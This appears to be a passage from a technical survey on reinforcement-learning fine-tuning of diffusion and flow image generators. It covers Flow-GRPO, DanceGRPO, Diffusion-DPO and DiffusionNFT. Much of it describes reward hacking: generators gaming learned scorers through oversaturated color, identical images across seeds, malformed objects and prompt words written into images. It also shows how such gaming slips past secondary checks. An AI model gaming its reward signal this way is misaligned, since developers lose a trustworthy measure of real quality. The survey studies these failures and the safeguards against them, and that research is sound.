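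$$\rho_t = \frac{p_\theta(y_{t-1}\mid y_t,x)}{p_{\text{old}}(y_{t-1}\mid y_t,x)}, \qquad \text{maximize } \min\big(\rho_t A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\kappa, 1+\kappa)\,A_i\big)$$

With $\kappa = 0.2$, making a good step more than 1.2 times as likely brings no further gain, so one lucky image can't change the generator too much at once.

#### Why flow models need added noise

These probabilities pose a problem for flow-matching models, which normally have no randomness after the starting noise. The time $t$ now runs from 1 for pure noise to 0 for the finished image. At each step of length $\Delta$, the model predicts a velocity $v$ and moves the image by $-v\Delta$.

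Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, give two reasons why this doesn't suit GRPO. The probabilities in $\rho_t$ become expensive to compute, and the generator explores too little, because only the starting noise distinguishes one attempt from another. They therefore add noise at every step:

$$y_{t-\Delta} = y_t - v\Delta - \frac{\sigma_t^2 \Delta}{2t}\,\hat n + \sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta}\,\epsilon, \qquad \hat n = y_t + (1-t)\,v$$

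Here $\hat n$ is the model's estimate of the noise already in the image, $\epsilon$ is fresh noise and $\sigma_t$ controls how much of it to add. The first two terms are the ordinary step. The third removes a little of the old noise, and the fourth adds fresh noise to replace it.

Suppose $t = 0.5$, $\sigma_t = 0.7$ and $\Delta = 0.1$. The noise in the image has a standard deviation of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25. Leaving the ordinary step aside, the third term reduces the standard deviation to 0.451 and the variance to 0.203. The fresh noise adds 0.049, which brings the variance back to about 0.25. With small steps, the images at each stage have nearly the same distribution as before, but each step is now a random draw from a normal distribution, so its probability is easy to calculate. Diffusion models don't need this change because their standard samplers already add noise at each step.

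Too little added noise slows learning, while too much ruins the images. Liu and colleagues also found that training works with rougher images. They used 10 denoising steps in training and the usual 40 afterwards, which made training more than four times as fast without lowering the final reward.

Fine-tuning with PickScore as the reward and a KL penalty raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's average PickScore on test prompts from 21.72 to 23.31. The paper's best-known result, a rise from 63 to 95 percent on the GenEval benchmark, doesn't show how well training on human preferences works, because the reward came from an object detector checking counts, colors and positions by fixed rules.

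#### DanceGRPO

Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025) developed a similar method, *DanceGRPO*, for both images and video. They start every output in a group from the same noise, because different starting noise made video training unstable and led to exploitation. Sharing the noise probably helps because differences in score within a group then come only from the random choices at each step, which training reinforces. They omit the KL penalty by default because it made little difference. To combine several scorers, they add the advantages instead of the raw scores, because the scorers use different scales.

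Stable Diffusion was fine-tuned with several methods, once on HPS v2.1 and once on CLIP score. The table shows the score each method reached on the metric it was trained on in that run.

| Method | HPS v2.1 | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.239 | 0.363 |
| DPO | 0.241 | 0.367 |
| DDPO | 0.297 | 0.381 |
| ReFL | 0.357 | 0.418 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.365 | 0.421 |

These figures measure how well each method raises a score, not whether people prefer the images. ReFL scores nearly as high as DanceGRPO, so the main argument for DanceGRPO is that it works with any scorer and avoids the memory needed to backpropagate through one, which is especially large for video. Xue and colleagues also trained on more than 10,000 prompts, and they describe DDPO and DPOK as unstable on all but small prompt sets.

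### Learning from pairs without a scorer

Diffusion-DPO (Wallace et al., 2024) trains the generator directly on comparisons. It adapts direct preference optimization, the method used to train UnifiedReward-Flex on pairs of texts. Direct preference optimization compares each text's probability under the model being trained with its probability under the original model. The probability of a whole image is impractical to calculate, so Diffusion-DPO uses denoising errors instead.

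For each comparison, training adds noise $\epsilon$ to both images. The generator in training and a frozen copy of the original then predict that noise. For a noisy image $y_t$, let

$$\delta(y_t) = \|\epsilon - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(y_t,x)\|^2 - \|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(y_t,x)\|^2$$

This is positive if the new generator predicts the noise better than the original does. Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Towards General Preference Alignment*, give the loss as

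$$L = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,T\,\omega_t\,[\delta(y_t^w) - \delta(y_t^l)]\big)$$

where $w$ marks the winner, $l$ the loser, $T$ is the number of steps and $\omega_t$ weights the noise levels. This is the Bradley–Terry loss with $\delta$ in place of a score.

Suppose the original generator's error is 0.50 on both images. If the new generator's error is 0.48 on the winner and 0.51 on the loser, the difference in brackets is 0.03. If $\beta T\omega_t$ is 100, the loss is $-\log\sigma(3) \approx 0.05$, down from 0.69 at the start. The loss depends only on the gap between the two errors, so errors of 0.52 and 0.55 would give the same loss even though the new generator would have become worse at producing both images.

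Diffusion-DPO needs no scorer and generates no images during training, which reduces the compute required. It can train directly on an existing collection such as Pick-a-Pic. But the comparisons stay fixed as the generator changes, so they can't correct new faults. Hu and colleagues address this in a 2026 variant that draws new pairs from the previous version of the generator and uses a preference model to choose the winners. Training then relies on a learned judge again, as it does whenever a scorer labels the pairs. VideoReward, for example, labeled them for the video generator described earlier.

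### Learning on the forward process

DiffusionNFT also learns from new, scored images, but it doesn't need the probabilities of the steps that produced them. It works on the forward process, which adds noise to finished images. Ban and colleagues used it with their Arena scorer.

The current generator makes a group of images for a prompt, and each image gets a weight $\tilde r$ between 0 and 1 according to its reward relative to the group. Training then adds noise to the finished image. Since it knows both the image and the noise, it also knows the correct velocity, $v_{\text{target}}$. Let $v_{\text{old}}$ be the velocity predicted by the generator that made the image, and $v_\theta$ the prediction of the generator in training. DiffusionNFT forms a positive and a negative prediction,

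$$v^+ = (1-\beta)\,v_{\text{old}} + \beta\,v_\theta, \qquad v^- = (1+\beta)\,v_{\text{old}} - \beta\,v_\theta$$

and minimizes

$$L = \tilde r\,\|v^+ - v_{\text{target}}\|^2 + (1-\tilde r)\,\|v^- - v_{\text{target}}\|^2$$

The positive prediction moves from the old one in the same direction as the new generator, and the negative prediction moves the opposite way. For a single image, setting the derivative to zero gives the lowest loss at

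$$v_\theta = v_{\text{old}} + \frac{2\tilde r - 1}{\beta}\,(v_{\text{target}} - v_{\text{old}})$$

With $\beta = 1$ and a weight of 0.9, the best prediction lies 80 percent of the way from the old velocity to the velocity that leads to this image. A weight of 0.5 leaves the prediction unchanged. A weight of 0.2 moves it 60 percent of that distance in the opposite direction, so the generator also learns from poor images by moving away from them.

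The loss contains no step probabilities, so a flow model can keep its ordinary deterministic sampler. Computing the loss also requires only the finished images, not the intermediate sampling steps.

Ban and colleagues used DiffusionNFT to fine-tune two current generators on a combination of rewards. In blind votes by Arena's visitors, FLUX.2-dev's rating rose from 1,133 to 1,202, which corresponds to winning about 60 percent of comparisons with the original. Ideogram-4's rose from 1,204 to 1,224. The votes don't show how DiffusionNFT compares with other training methods.

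### How the methods compare

| Method | Must the scorer be differentiable? | New images during training? | How directly can the generator follow the scorer's errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReFL, DRaFT, AlignProp | Yes | Yes | Most directly, through a gradient for every pixel |
| DDPO, DPOK | No | Yes | Less directly, through the scores of sampled images |
| Flow-GRPO, DanceGRPO | No | Yes | Less directly, through relative scores within a group |
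| Diffusion-DPO | No scorer needed | No | Only through the labels, if a scorer chose the winners |
| DiffusionNFT | No | Yes | Less directly, through relative scores within a group |

Fine-tuning with a network's gradients can exploit its errors very precisely. Clark and colleagues fine-tuned a generator so that a classifier would label its pictures of mice as cats, and the generator added catlike textures but mostly kept the shape of a mouse. Methods that use only scores, not gradients, have to produce an overrated image by chance before they can reinforce it. That slows exploitation but doesn't prevent it, since training can build on each small success.

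Research published in 2026 uses the group-relative methods, DiffusionNFT and variants of Diffusion-DPO. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes rapid growth since mid-2025 in work based on Flow-GRPO, covering images, video, speech and 3D objects. Much of this work changes how Flow-GRPO samples. *FlowSE-GRPO* (2026), which removes noise from recorded speech, adds randomness only during a window of early steps and trains only on those steps. *OP-GRPO* (2026) trains partly on samples from earlier versions of the generator and corrects for the difference in probabilities. *Neighbor GRPO* (2025) avoids the added randomness altogether.

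## How fine-tuned generators exploit scorers

Detecting exploitation requires a second measurement that training didn't use. If that measurement stalls or falls while the score keeps rising, the generator is probably exploiting the scorer.

Human judges provide the best check on a scorer, but they are slow, so many studies use a second scorer. But two scorers can share errors. PickScore and HPS v2 both start from CLIP-H, so both could rise on images that people dislike. Two scores can also diverge for harmless reasons, since an object detector, for example, doesn't measure color. A fall in the second score is a good reason to look at the images, but it doesn't prove that they got worse.

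Average scores can also hide the problem. Suppose half of a generator's images gain 3 points on one score and lose 1 on another, while the other half do the reverse. Both averages rise by 1 point, but no image has improved on both scores. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore measure the share of images that beat the original generator's on every score, which they call the joint domination rate. In this example it would be zero. Their joint collapse rate is the share of images that do worse on every score.

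Exploitation can also start late, so an early check can miss it. Ba and colleagues fine-tuned a generator on CLIP score alone. After 200 steps, its CLIP score had risen by 3.4 percent, and its scores from two preference scorers, HPS and HP, had fallen by less than 0.1 percent. After 400 steps, CLIP was up 7.3 percent, HPS was down 2.8 percent and HP was down 4.4 percent.

### Early reports

Black and colleagues described two failures of DDPO in 2023. One reward was the size of the compressed image file. Random noise compresses badly, so it makes large files, and with enough training the images degraded into noise. The other reward compared the prompt with a description of the image by the vision-language model LLaVA. The generator drew the wrong number of turtles, eight, under the words "sixx ttutttas". LLaVA could use the lettering in its description, and rough lettering was apparently easier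 to learn than counting. Neither reward was a preference scorer, but preference scorers turned out to have similar weaknesses.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on one scorer while tracking another. They paired the aesthetic predictor with ImageReward, and PickScore with HPS v2 in both directions. If the second score fell or rose only slowly, they took this as a sign that the model was exploiting the first scorer. DDPO and AlignProp did worse on this test than the researchers' own method, TDPO, which estimates a separate reward for each denoising step.

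They also compared images with the same aesthetic score, about 7. AlignProp's images all had one painting style. DDPO's looked like photographs with similar sunlight and grassy backgrounds, even when the prompt was "shark" or "fish". TDPO's images were more varied, but *Explore or Converge?* (2026) later showed examples in which TDPO had also lost variety and left out parts of the prompt.

#### Scores for prompt fidelity

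Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models*, first measured how well scorers detect images that don't match their prompts. They made 50 images for each of 550 prompts with Stable Diffusion 2.1, and three people labeled each of the 27,500 images good or bad, mainly for prompt fidelity. On prompts that asked for a specific number of objects, CLIP scored a good image above a bad one 59.5 percent of the time, compared with 65.7 percent for ImageReward and 73.1 percent for PickScore.

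Heavy fine-tuning on any of these scorers, or on BLIP-2, made images less realistic and less faithful to their prompts, with missing objects, extra objects and wrong counts. When BLIP-2 was used only to select images, its choices got worse as the number of candidates rose from 16 to 256.

Kim and colleagues then changed the score to depend on how well the scorer distinguishes the prompt $x_0$ from similar prompts $x_1,\dots,x_m$ with different meanings:

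$$\tilde r(x_0,y) = \frac{e^{r(x_0,y)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=0}^{m} e^{r(x_j,y)/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ is a constant. Suppose the prompt is "two dogs", the alternatives are "three dogs" and "three cats", and $\tau = 0.5$. Image A scores 1.0, 0.9 and −1.0 on the three prompts, and image B scores 0.9, 0.1 and −1.0. A has the higher ordinary score, but it fits "three dogs" almost as well. The new score is 0.54 for A and 0.82 for B.

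Kim and colleagues applied this formula to ImageReward and PickScore and combined the results. Three annotators judged each of 60 sets of four images. With fine-tuning on score-weighted images, images made using the new score won about twice as many comparisons on prompt fidelity as they lost, and image quality was about the same. With DDPO, prompt fidelity improved even more, but image quality fell. The researchers suspect that the new score put little weight on quality because they had tuned it on labels that mostly concerned prompt fidelity. The effect would then have become visible under DDPO's stronger optimization.

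### The same picture from every seed

A fine-tuned generator can also lose variety, so that different starting noise, or seeds, gives nearly the same picture. Clark and colleagues saw this with DRaFT in 2023 and attributed it to deficiencies in the scorers. Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, argue that even a perfect scorer would have this effect. For any distribution $p$ of images for a prompt,

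$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\big[r(x,y)\big] \le \max_y r(x,y)$$

and the two sides are equal only if all the probability is on the highest-scoring images. If three excellent portraits score 9.0, 8.9 and 8.9, making each of them a third of the time gives an average of 8.93, while always making the first gives 9.0. Unless several images tie for the highest score, the generator with the best average makes the same image every time.

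The argument also explains why one of Clark and colleagues' remedies failed. They used dropout, randomly disabling more than 95 percent of the scorer during training. Averaged over the random choices, the result is still a fixed scorer with its own highest-scoring image.

The proof describes the result of unlimited training for a generator that could learn any distribution. To test how soon a real generator loses its variety, Jena and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the larger SDXL with DRaFT on PickScore and HPS v2. In one example, SDXL trained on PickScore drew an astronaut on a rainbow unicorn from six seeds, with almost the same pose and background each time. The fine-tuned generators also had lower CLIP scores than the originals and often produced cartoonish images when prompts asked for photos.

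In one study, 36 participants cast more than 1,500 votes comparing sets of nine images from these fine-tuned generators with sets from a modified version. The modified version used mostly the original generator's predictions in the early steps, which largely determine the composition, and the fine-tuned generator's predictions in the later steps. Participants preferred its sets for variety and quality, with no loss of prompt fidelity. They had to see whole sets because a single image can't show a lack of variety.

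### Janus-Pro with four kinds of reward

Hong and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the same generator, Janus-Pro, on different rewards and compared the results. Janus-Pro produces an image as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model generates text. Separate runs used HPS, the object detector Grounding DINO, ORM (a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt), and HPS and Grounding DINO together. Training lasted about 3,000 steps, but the measurements for the HPS run began to collapse soon after step 1,200.

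| Reward | Effect on other measures | Look of the images |
|---|---|---|
| HPS | Aesthetic score rose; object detection and prompt matching fell | Saturated colors, vivid backgrounds |
| Object detector | HPS, aesthetic score and image quality fell | Simple scenes centered on the named objects |
| Prompt-matching model | HPS, aesthetic score and image quality fell | Simple scenes centered on the named objects |
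| HPS and detector | Steadier, moderate gains | Still saturated and unrealistic |

PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward didn't rise consistently under any of the rewards. All four runs also produced the same kinds of malformed objects, such as tennis rackets bent into impossible shapes, duplicated limbs, and a human body merged with a bear's head.

Combining HPS with the detector only partly helped because neither reward reliably penalizes such defects. The combined run also improved mainly on HPS, so its images stayed oversaturated. Ban and colleagues likewise saw image quality decline when they trained only on Arena preferences.

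#### Whether scorers detect defects

To test the rewards directly, Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one with visible defects. A scorer received 1 point per pair for giving the clean image the higher score and half a point for a tie.

| Scorer | Correct | Tied | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
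| Prompt-matching model | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

The sampling error is about 3.5 points, so HPS did no better than chance, and the aesthetic predictor probably tends to score the defective images higher. The detector gave both images the same score in 71 percent of the pairs, and it was right on 78 percent of the rest. If a deformed bear and a normal one get the same score, training doesn't steer the generator away from the deformed one.

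ImageReward did best among the existing scorers. Its annotators followed rules that usually put realism above prompt fidelity, which may have helped, but ImageReward also started from a different network than HPS.

#### ArtifactReward

Hong and colleagues built ArtifactReward to penalize these defects. They ask the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts, and the score is the probability of "no" relative to "yes". They tuned the model's instruction, not its weights, using about 200 labeled images. An automatic procedure repeatedly revised the instruction in response to misclassified images and kept the versions that best separated clean images from defective ones. The final instruction mentions irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and includes a direction to ignore deliberate artistic styles. They don't say whether the 202 test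 pairs were separate from the images used for tuning, so 0.80 may overstate ArtifactReward's accuracy on new images.

They then repeated the training with ArtifactReward as an additional reward. The table shows GPT-4o's ratings of images from the 7-billion-parameter Janus-Pro on the WISE benchmark.

| Reward | Realism | Realism with ArtifactReward | Aesthetics | Aesthetics with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
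| None | 0.547 | – | 0.553 | – |
| HPS | 0.475 | 0.661 | 0.653 | 0.582 |
| Object detector | 0.517 | 0.630 | 0.544 | 0.547 |
| Prompt-matching model | 0.580 | 0.636 | 0.598 | 0.584 |
| HPS and detector | 0.570 | 0.647 | 0.676 | 0.588 |

Training on HPS alone made the images more attractive but less realistic than the original generator's. Adding ArtifactReward raised realism above the original level in every run. It also removed most of the aesthetic gain from HPS, perhaps because some of that gain came from exaggerated color.

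By contrast, training the 1-billion-parameter version on HPS alone raised realism from 0.355 to 0.452, and the other rewards raised it too. The same scorer and training method can therefore help a weak generator and harm a better one, probably because the weak generator has more room for real improvement before further gains in score have to come from the scorer's errors.

Only models rated the fine-tuned generators, so the size of these gains is uncertain. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL could overlook the same defects, and a generator trained on ArtifactReward would then learn to produce them. A human comparison of images made with and without ArtifactReward would show whether people see the improvement.

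### Why exploitation happens

A scorer's errors alone don't explain why quality falls. Suppose each score is the true quality plus a random error unrelated to quality, and the errors have half the standard deviation of quality. Among images with high scores, error would then account for about 20 percent of the advantage in score, and quality for the rest. Training on the score would still improve the images, but by less than the increase in score.

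Quality falls only if the scorer's errors grow as the generator moves away from the images in the scorer's training comparisons. Suppose people's liking for color saturation $s$ is $2s - s^2$, which rises until $s = 1$ and then falls. If the images in the comparisons all have saturation between 0 and 0.8, people prefer the more saturated image in every pair, other things being equal, and a scorer that learned $1.2s$ would rank every pair correctly. But this score keeps rising after $s = 1$, so training a generator on it can push saturation past the level people like most. At $s = 2$, the score is 2.4, but people like the image no more than one with no color.

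Only comparisons with oversaturated images could correct this error, and such images are rare until a generator has trained on the score.

The second cause is that a single number combines many qualities. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls this compression, because outputs of very different value can get the same score. A gain in one quality can also offset a loss in another. Brighter color may require only a small change throughout the image, while a correct hand requires precise structure. If both add the same amount to the score, training will usually brighten the color first, and it can keep doing so while the hands get worse.

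The third cause is training, which favors whatever raises the score most easily, whether that is real quality or an error in the scorer. *Refining Alignment Framework for Diffusion Models with Intermediate-Step Preference Ranking* (2025) warns that the risk is greatest when a generator trains on very simple prompts for too long. A simple prompt leaves more of the picture unspecified, so the generator can change more of it to raise the score. This also explains the voice-like noises in music trained on TuneJury's scores and the shift toward White faces in images optimized for HPS.

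Ba and colleagues propose another cause. They made 50 images for each of 20 prompts and found that the highest score good images can reach differs from prompt to prompt. Many methods use a loss of the form $C - r(x,y)$ with the same target $C$ for every prompt, which they argue pushes scores for some prompts past what a good image can reach. However, $C$ is a constant, so it disappears from the gradient and can't affect training with this loss. They also argue, more plausibly, that training keeps pushing scores up for prompts whose images are already about as good as the generator can make them. Some of the difference between prompts may also arise because Bradley–Terry scores can include a different arbitrary constant for each prompt.

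They also argue that generators exploit weak scorers more, and Kim and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. On two sets of human choices, CLIP matched the human choice 60.3 percent of the time and HPS 72.9 percent. But HPS does no better than chance on Hong and colleagues' defective images.

### Do methods that use the scorer's gradient exploit it more?

In *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024) suggest that generators fine-tuned using a scorer's gradient exploit the scorer, because the gradient shows directly which changes raise the score. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 on ImageReward with five methods, using 1.5 million prompts. Their own method is a policy gradient similar to DDPO. For each of 400 prompts, five people compared the image from this method with one from each of the other methods.

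| Method | Uses the scorer's gradient | ImageReward score | Human rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReFL | Yes | 1.290 | 4 |
| Policy gradient | No | 0.845 | 1 |
| DRaFT | Yes | 0.818 | 3 |
| Training on score-weighted images | No | 0.438 | 2 |
| RAFT | No | 0.338 | 5 |

ReFL got by far the highest score but ranked fourth in human evaluation. Its images, like some of DRaFT's, were full of unnecessary detail and fine-grained noise. This is clear evidence of exploitation, but it doesn't show that using the scorer's gradient was responsible, because ReFL also pushed the score much further than the other methods. A policy-gradient method that reached ReFL's score of 1.290 might have produced images just as bad.

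The comparison between DRaFT and the policy gradient is fairer because their scores are almost equal. People preferred the policy gradient, but it also kept the generator's original training loss on captioned images, which DRaFT doesn't use, and this may account for some of the difference. The extra loss isn't enough to prevent exploitation, because ReFL normally includes one too.

Other experiments suggest that the speed of training matters more than whether it uses the scorer's gradient. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues found that, at equal aesthetic scores, images lost variety both with AlignProp, which uses the gradient, and with DDPO, which doesn't. When they raised DDPO's updates per round of images from 2 to 100, it learned faster and exploited the scorer more. Hong and colleagues also used reinforcement learning without the scorers' gradients, and it produced malformed objects with every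 reward they used.

Gradient methods therefore start exploiting a scorer sooner, but there is little evidence that they exploit it more than other methods do at the same score. Methods that need only scores also give little protection, since DanceGRPO can raise a score as far as ReFL can.

### Signs and checks

Comparing a fine-tuned generator's images with the original generator's, using the same prompts and seeds, can reveal whether it is exploiting the scorer. A single image with suspiciously vivid color proves little, because the prompt may call for it, as a prompt for a carnival would.

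Variety needs a measure that ignores changes in style. FID between the two generators' images would rise if every picture became a cartoon, even if the cartoons varied as much as the original pictures had. Jena and colleagues instead compare how widely the images' features spread in each direction. If $\lambda_i$ and $\lambda'_i$ are the eigenvalues of the two covariance matrices, in order of size, their distance is

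$$\sum_i (\lambda_i - \lambda'_i)^2$$

It is zero when the two sets are equally spread out, even if they look completely different.

A scorer works as a check on a generator only while it is kept out of that generator's training. For instance, once a developer adds ArtifactReward to the reward, a rise in its score no longer shows that defects have become rarer, so people or another model have to look for them.

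| Sign | Where it appeared | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Saturated color | Janus-Pro trained on HPS | Measure average saturation before and after training, and ask people which images look natural |
| Sameness across seeds | DRaFT with PickScore and HPS v2 | Make 50 images per prompt and compare their spread; show people sets, not single images |
| Unrequested detail | ReFL and DRaFT with ImageReward | Compare compressed file sizes at the same resolution, and list objects the prompt doesn't mention |
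| Malformed objects | Janus-Pro with all four rewards | Have people inspect hands, limbs and tools, or use a judge that has passed a test on clean and defective pairs |
| Style drift | DRaFT on prompts for photos | Use prompts that name a style, and count how many images have it |
| Prompt words written in the picture | DDPO with LLaVA | Cover the lettering and score the image again |

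## Guarding against exploitation

The simplest safeguard is to stop training before the images get worse. Other safeguards change the reward itself, which takes more tuning and often more computation.

### Stopping early

A developer can stop early by saving versions of the generator during training, testing each on a measure that training didn't use, and keeping the best. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev to raise its HPS v2 score and saw severe oversaturation from around step 160, while the score kept rising. Keeping an earlier version would have avoided the worst of the oversaturation.

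But the measure has to detect the fault. The generator tuned on HPS v2 produced oversaturated sample images, yet it scored higher than the original on PickScore, ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor. A developer who relied on those three scorers would have let training continue. The generator's results fell only on tests of prompt fidelity, including UniGenBench, where an AI judge checks specific points in each image. Its score there fell from 61.3 to 58.8.

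A vision-language model can also inspect the images directly. Ba and colleagues had GPT-4o look for early signs of collapse at fixed intervals, using descriptions of how images tend to go wrong with each scorer. If it finds any, training returns to an earlier version of the model and drops the scorer responsible. GPT-4o agreed with human experts on 90.5 percent of 200 test samples, and the checks cost about 0.4 percent as much as the training.

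Stopping training early can't help if every version is worse than the original. When Ban and colleagues fine-tuned FLUX.2-dev on PickScore alone, Gemini 3.5 Flash preferred the original generator to all five versions they tested. The best version's win rate against the original was 0.461 with Gemini as the judge and 0.517 with GPT-5.4.

### A KL penalty

Like DPOK, Flow-GRPO can use a KL penalty to keep the generator close to the original. In Flow-GRPO, the divergence for one denoising step has a simple form:

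$$\frac{\|\mu_\theta - \mu_{\text{ref}}\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2\Delta}$$

Here $\mu_\theta$ and $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ are the means that the fine-tuned and original generators predict for the next image, and $\sigma_t^2\Delta$ is the variance of the added noise.

A standard result shows how the penalty affects rare images. If training maximizes the average score minus $\beta$ times the divergence, the best possible generator produces images with probability

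$$p(y \mid x) \propto p_{\text{pre}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $p_{\text{pre}}$ is the original generator. Suppose ordinary images score 0, and the original makes one overrated image, which scores 2, once in a million attempts. With $\beta = 0.5$, that image becomes $e^4 \approx 55$ times as common relative to ordinary ones, so it stays very rare. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about 485 million, and the generator makes almost nothing else. The penalty depends only on how far the generator moves, so a penalty strong enough to suppress the overrated image also suppresses an excellent image that is equally rare and has the same score.

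Liu and colleagues, who developed Flow-GRPO, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three rewards with and without the penalty. The table shows how well each version did on its own task and on two measures that training didn't use, ImageReward and DeQA, a model that scores image quality.

| Training reward | KL penalty | Result on the task | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 4.07 | 0.87 |
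| Object detector | No | 95% | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| Object detector | Yes | 95% | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Accuracy of lettering | No | 93% | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Accuracy of lettering | Yes | 92% | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | No | 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

With the detector and lettering rewards, the penalty preserved image quality and barely lowered the task result, but training took longer. Stopping the unpenalized training early would not have worked as well, because the task result would have been lower. With PickScore, the two outside measures looked fine with or without the penalty, but without it the images converged on a single style and different seeds gave nearly identical pictures. Liu and colleagues still saw exploitation on some prompts even with the penalty.

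*What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (2026) examined the released Flow-GRPO generators. Without the penalty, every image had the same pale background. Results fell by more than 0.1 on ten prompts without the penalty and on one prompt with it. For "a white sandwich", the success rate fell from 0.28 to 0.03 without the penalty but rose to 0.84 with it. Fine-tuning also reduced the average distance between images for the same prompt from 0.36 to 0.24, apparently even with the penalty.

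The penalty's strength needs tuning for each training method. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) found that a stronger penalty preserves more variety but lowers scores for prompt fidelity and preference, and that its own method needs a weaker penalty than Flow-GRPO does. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) trained a version of FLUX.2 on several rewards at once. A moderate penalty ($\beta = 0.001$) reduced early exploitation of PickScore and HPS, and the final generator followed prompts better.

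*GARDO* (2025) argues that an ordinary KL penalty slows learning and discourages the generator from finding good images that the original generator rarely makes. It therefore applies the penalty only to outputs whose scores are uncertain and updates the reference generator during training. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* describes DDRL, whose penalty measures divergence from real training data instead of from the original generator. Apart from a constant, that penalty is the ordinary training loss on real images, so it resembles the second loss in ReFL.

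A weak penalty doesn't guarantee protection. Ban and colleagues trained with one, weighted at 0.0001 for FLUX.2-dev, but training on PickScore alone still made the generator worse according to Gemini.

### Averaging several scorers

An image that exploits one scorer may get a low score from another, so developers often add scores together. When Wang and colleagues added CLIP score to HPS v2, the result on UniGenBench rose from 58.8 to 61.8, slightly above the original generator's 61.3. The images were less oversaturated, but the problem didn't disappear.

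Adding more scorers doesn't always prevent exploitation. For one comparison, Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev with a published recipe that combines PickScore, HPS v2 and CLIP score, and adds an object detector and a lettering reward at some stages. The trained model's win rate against the original generator was 0.290 with Gemini as the judge and 0.396 with GPT-5.4. In a combined score, as in a single one, gains in one area can offset losses in another, and any errors the scorers share remain.

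Ba and colleagues tested weighted sums of four scorers (CLIP, HPS, ICT and HP) on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo. With the best weights they tried, 13.4 percent of images beat the original model's on all four scores, compared with 13.7 percent when they trained on HP alone. Training a separate generator on each scorer and averaging the changes in the generators' weights gave at most 11.2 percent. If each score were an independent coin flip, the figure would be 6.3 percent.

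#### A separate target for each prompt

Ba and colleagues' own method replaces the sum with a set of target scores for each prompt. The original generator makes 50 images for a prompt, and the method keeps those that no other image dominates. One image dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. Suppose two scorers give three images scores of (0.9, 0.5), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.5, 0.4). The first two don't dominate each other, but both dominate the third. The undominated images form the Pareto frontier, and training moves the scores of dominated images toward it.

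The method uses optimal transport, the matching behind the Wasserstein distance, to decide which image should move toward which point on the frontier. The matching minimizes the total squared distance between the images' scores and their target scores. Because the distance is squared, the pull on an image weakens as its scores approach the target, whereas a weighted sum keeps pushing scores upward at full strength however high they already are.

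After this stage, training drops the scorers that GPT-4o flagged and continues with ICT and HP, which predicted human choices best. The targets now come from the generator's own latest images, so they can rise during training and no longer impose a fixed limit on the scores.

The final generator beat the original on both ICT and HP for 48.0 percent of images, compared with 36.2 percent after training on HP alone. It beat the original on all four scores for 17.1 percent of images. Training had used all four scorers at some point, so these figures aren't an independent check. Scores from PickScore and ImageReward, which weren't used in training, rose only slightly, from 22.74 to 22.82 and from 1.15 to 1.18 respectively.

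Ten annotators preferred the new generator's images to the original generator's 76.3 percent of the time, and to those of a generator trained on HP alone 61.3 percent of the time. Ba and colleagues describe a test with 300 prompts, but all seven published percentages match whole numbers out of 93. If each comparison has only 93 judgments, the 95 percent interval for the 61.3 percent figure runs from about 51 to 71 percent. The annotators' preferences are still better evidence of improvement than the scores.

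### Ranking outputs in pairs

GRPO divides the differences between scores by their standard deviation, which can turn trivial differences into strong training signals. Suppose four images for one prompt score 0.310, 0.311, 0.312 and 0.313. The mean is 0.3115 and the standard deviation is about 0.00112, so the advantages are

$$\frac{-0.0015}{0.00112} \approx -1.34, \qquad -0.45, \qquad 0.45, \qquad 1.34$$

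Scores that differ only in the third decimal place can give exactly the same advantages as scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The generator then learns as much from a tiny difference, which may be due to a slight bias toward saturated color, as from a large difference in quality. Wang and colleagues call this an "illusory advantage" and consider it a root cause of exploitation.

Wang and colleagues' method, Pref-GRPO, uses UnifiedReward-Think to compare every pair of images in a group. Each image's reward is its win rate, the share of its comparisons that it wins. They argue that win rates are more spread out than raw scores, so normalization no longer exaggerates small differences.

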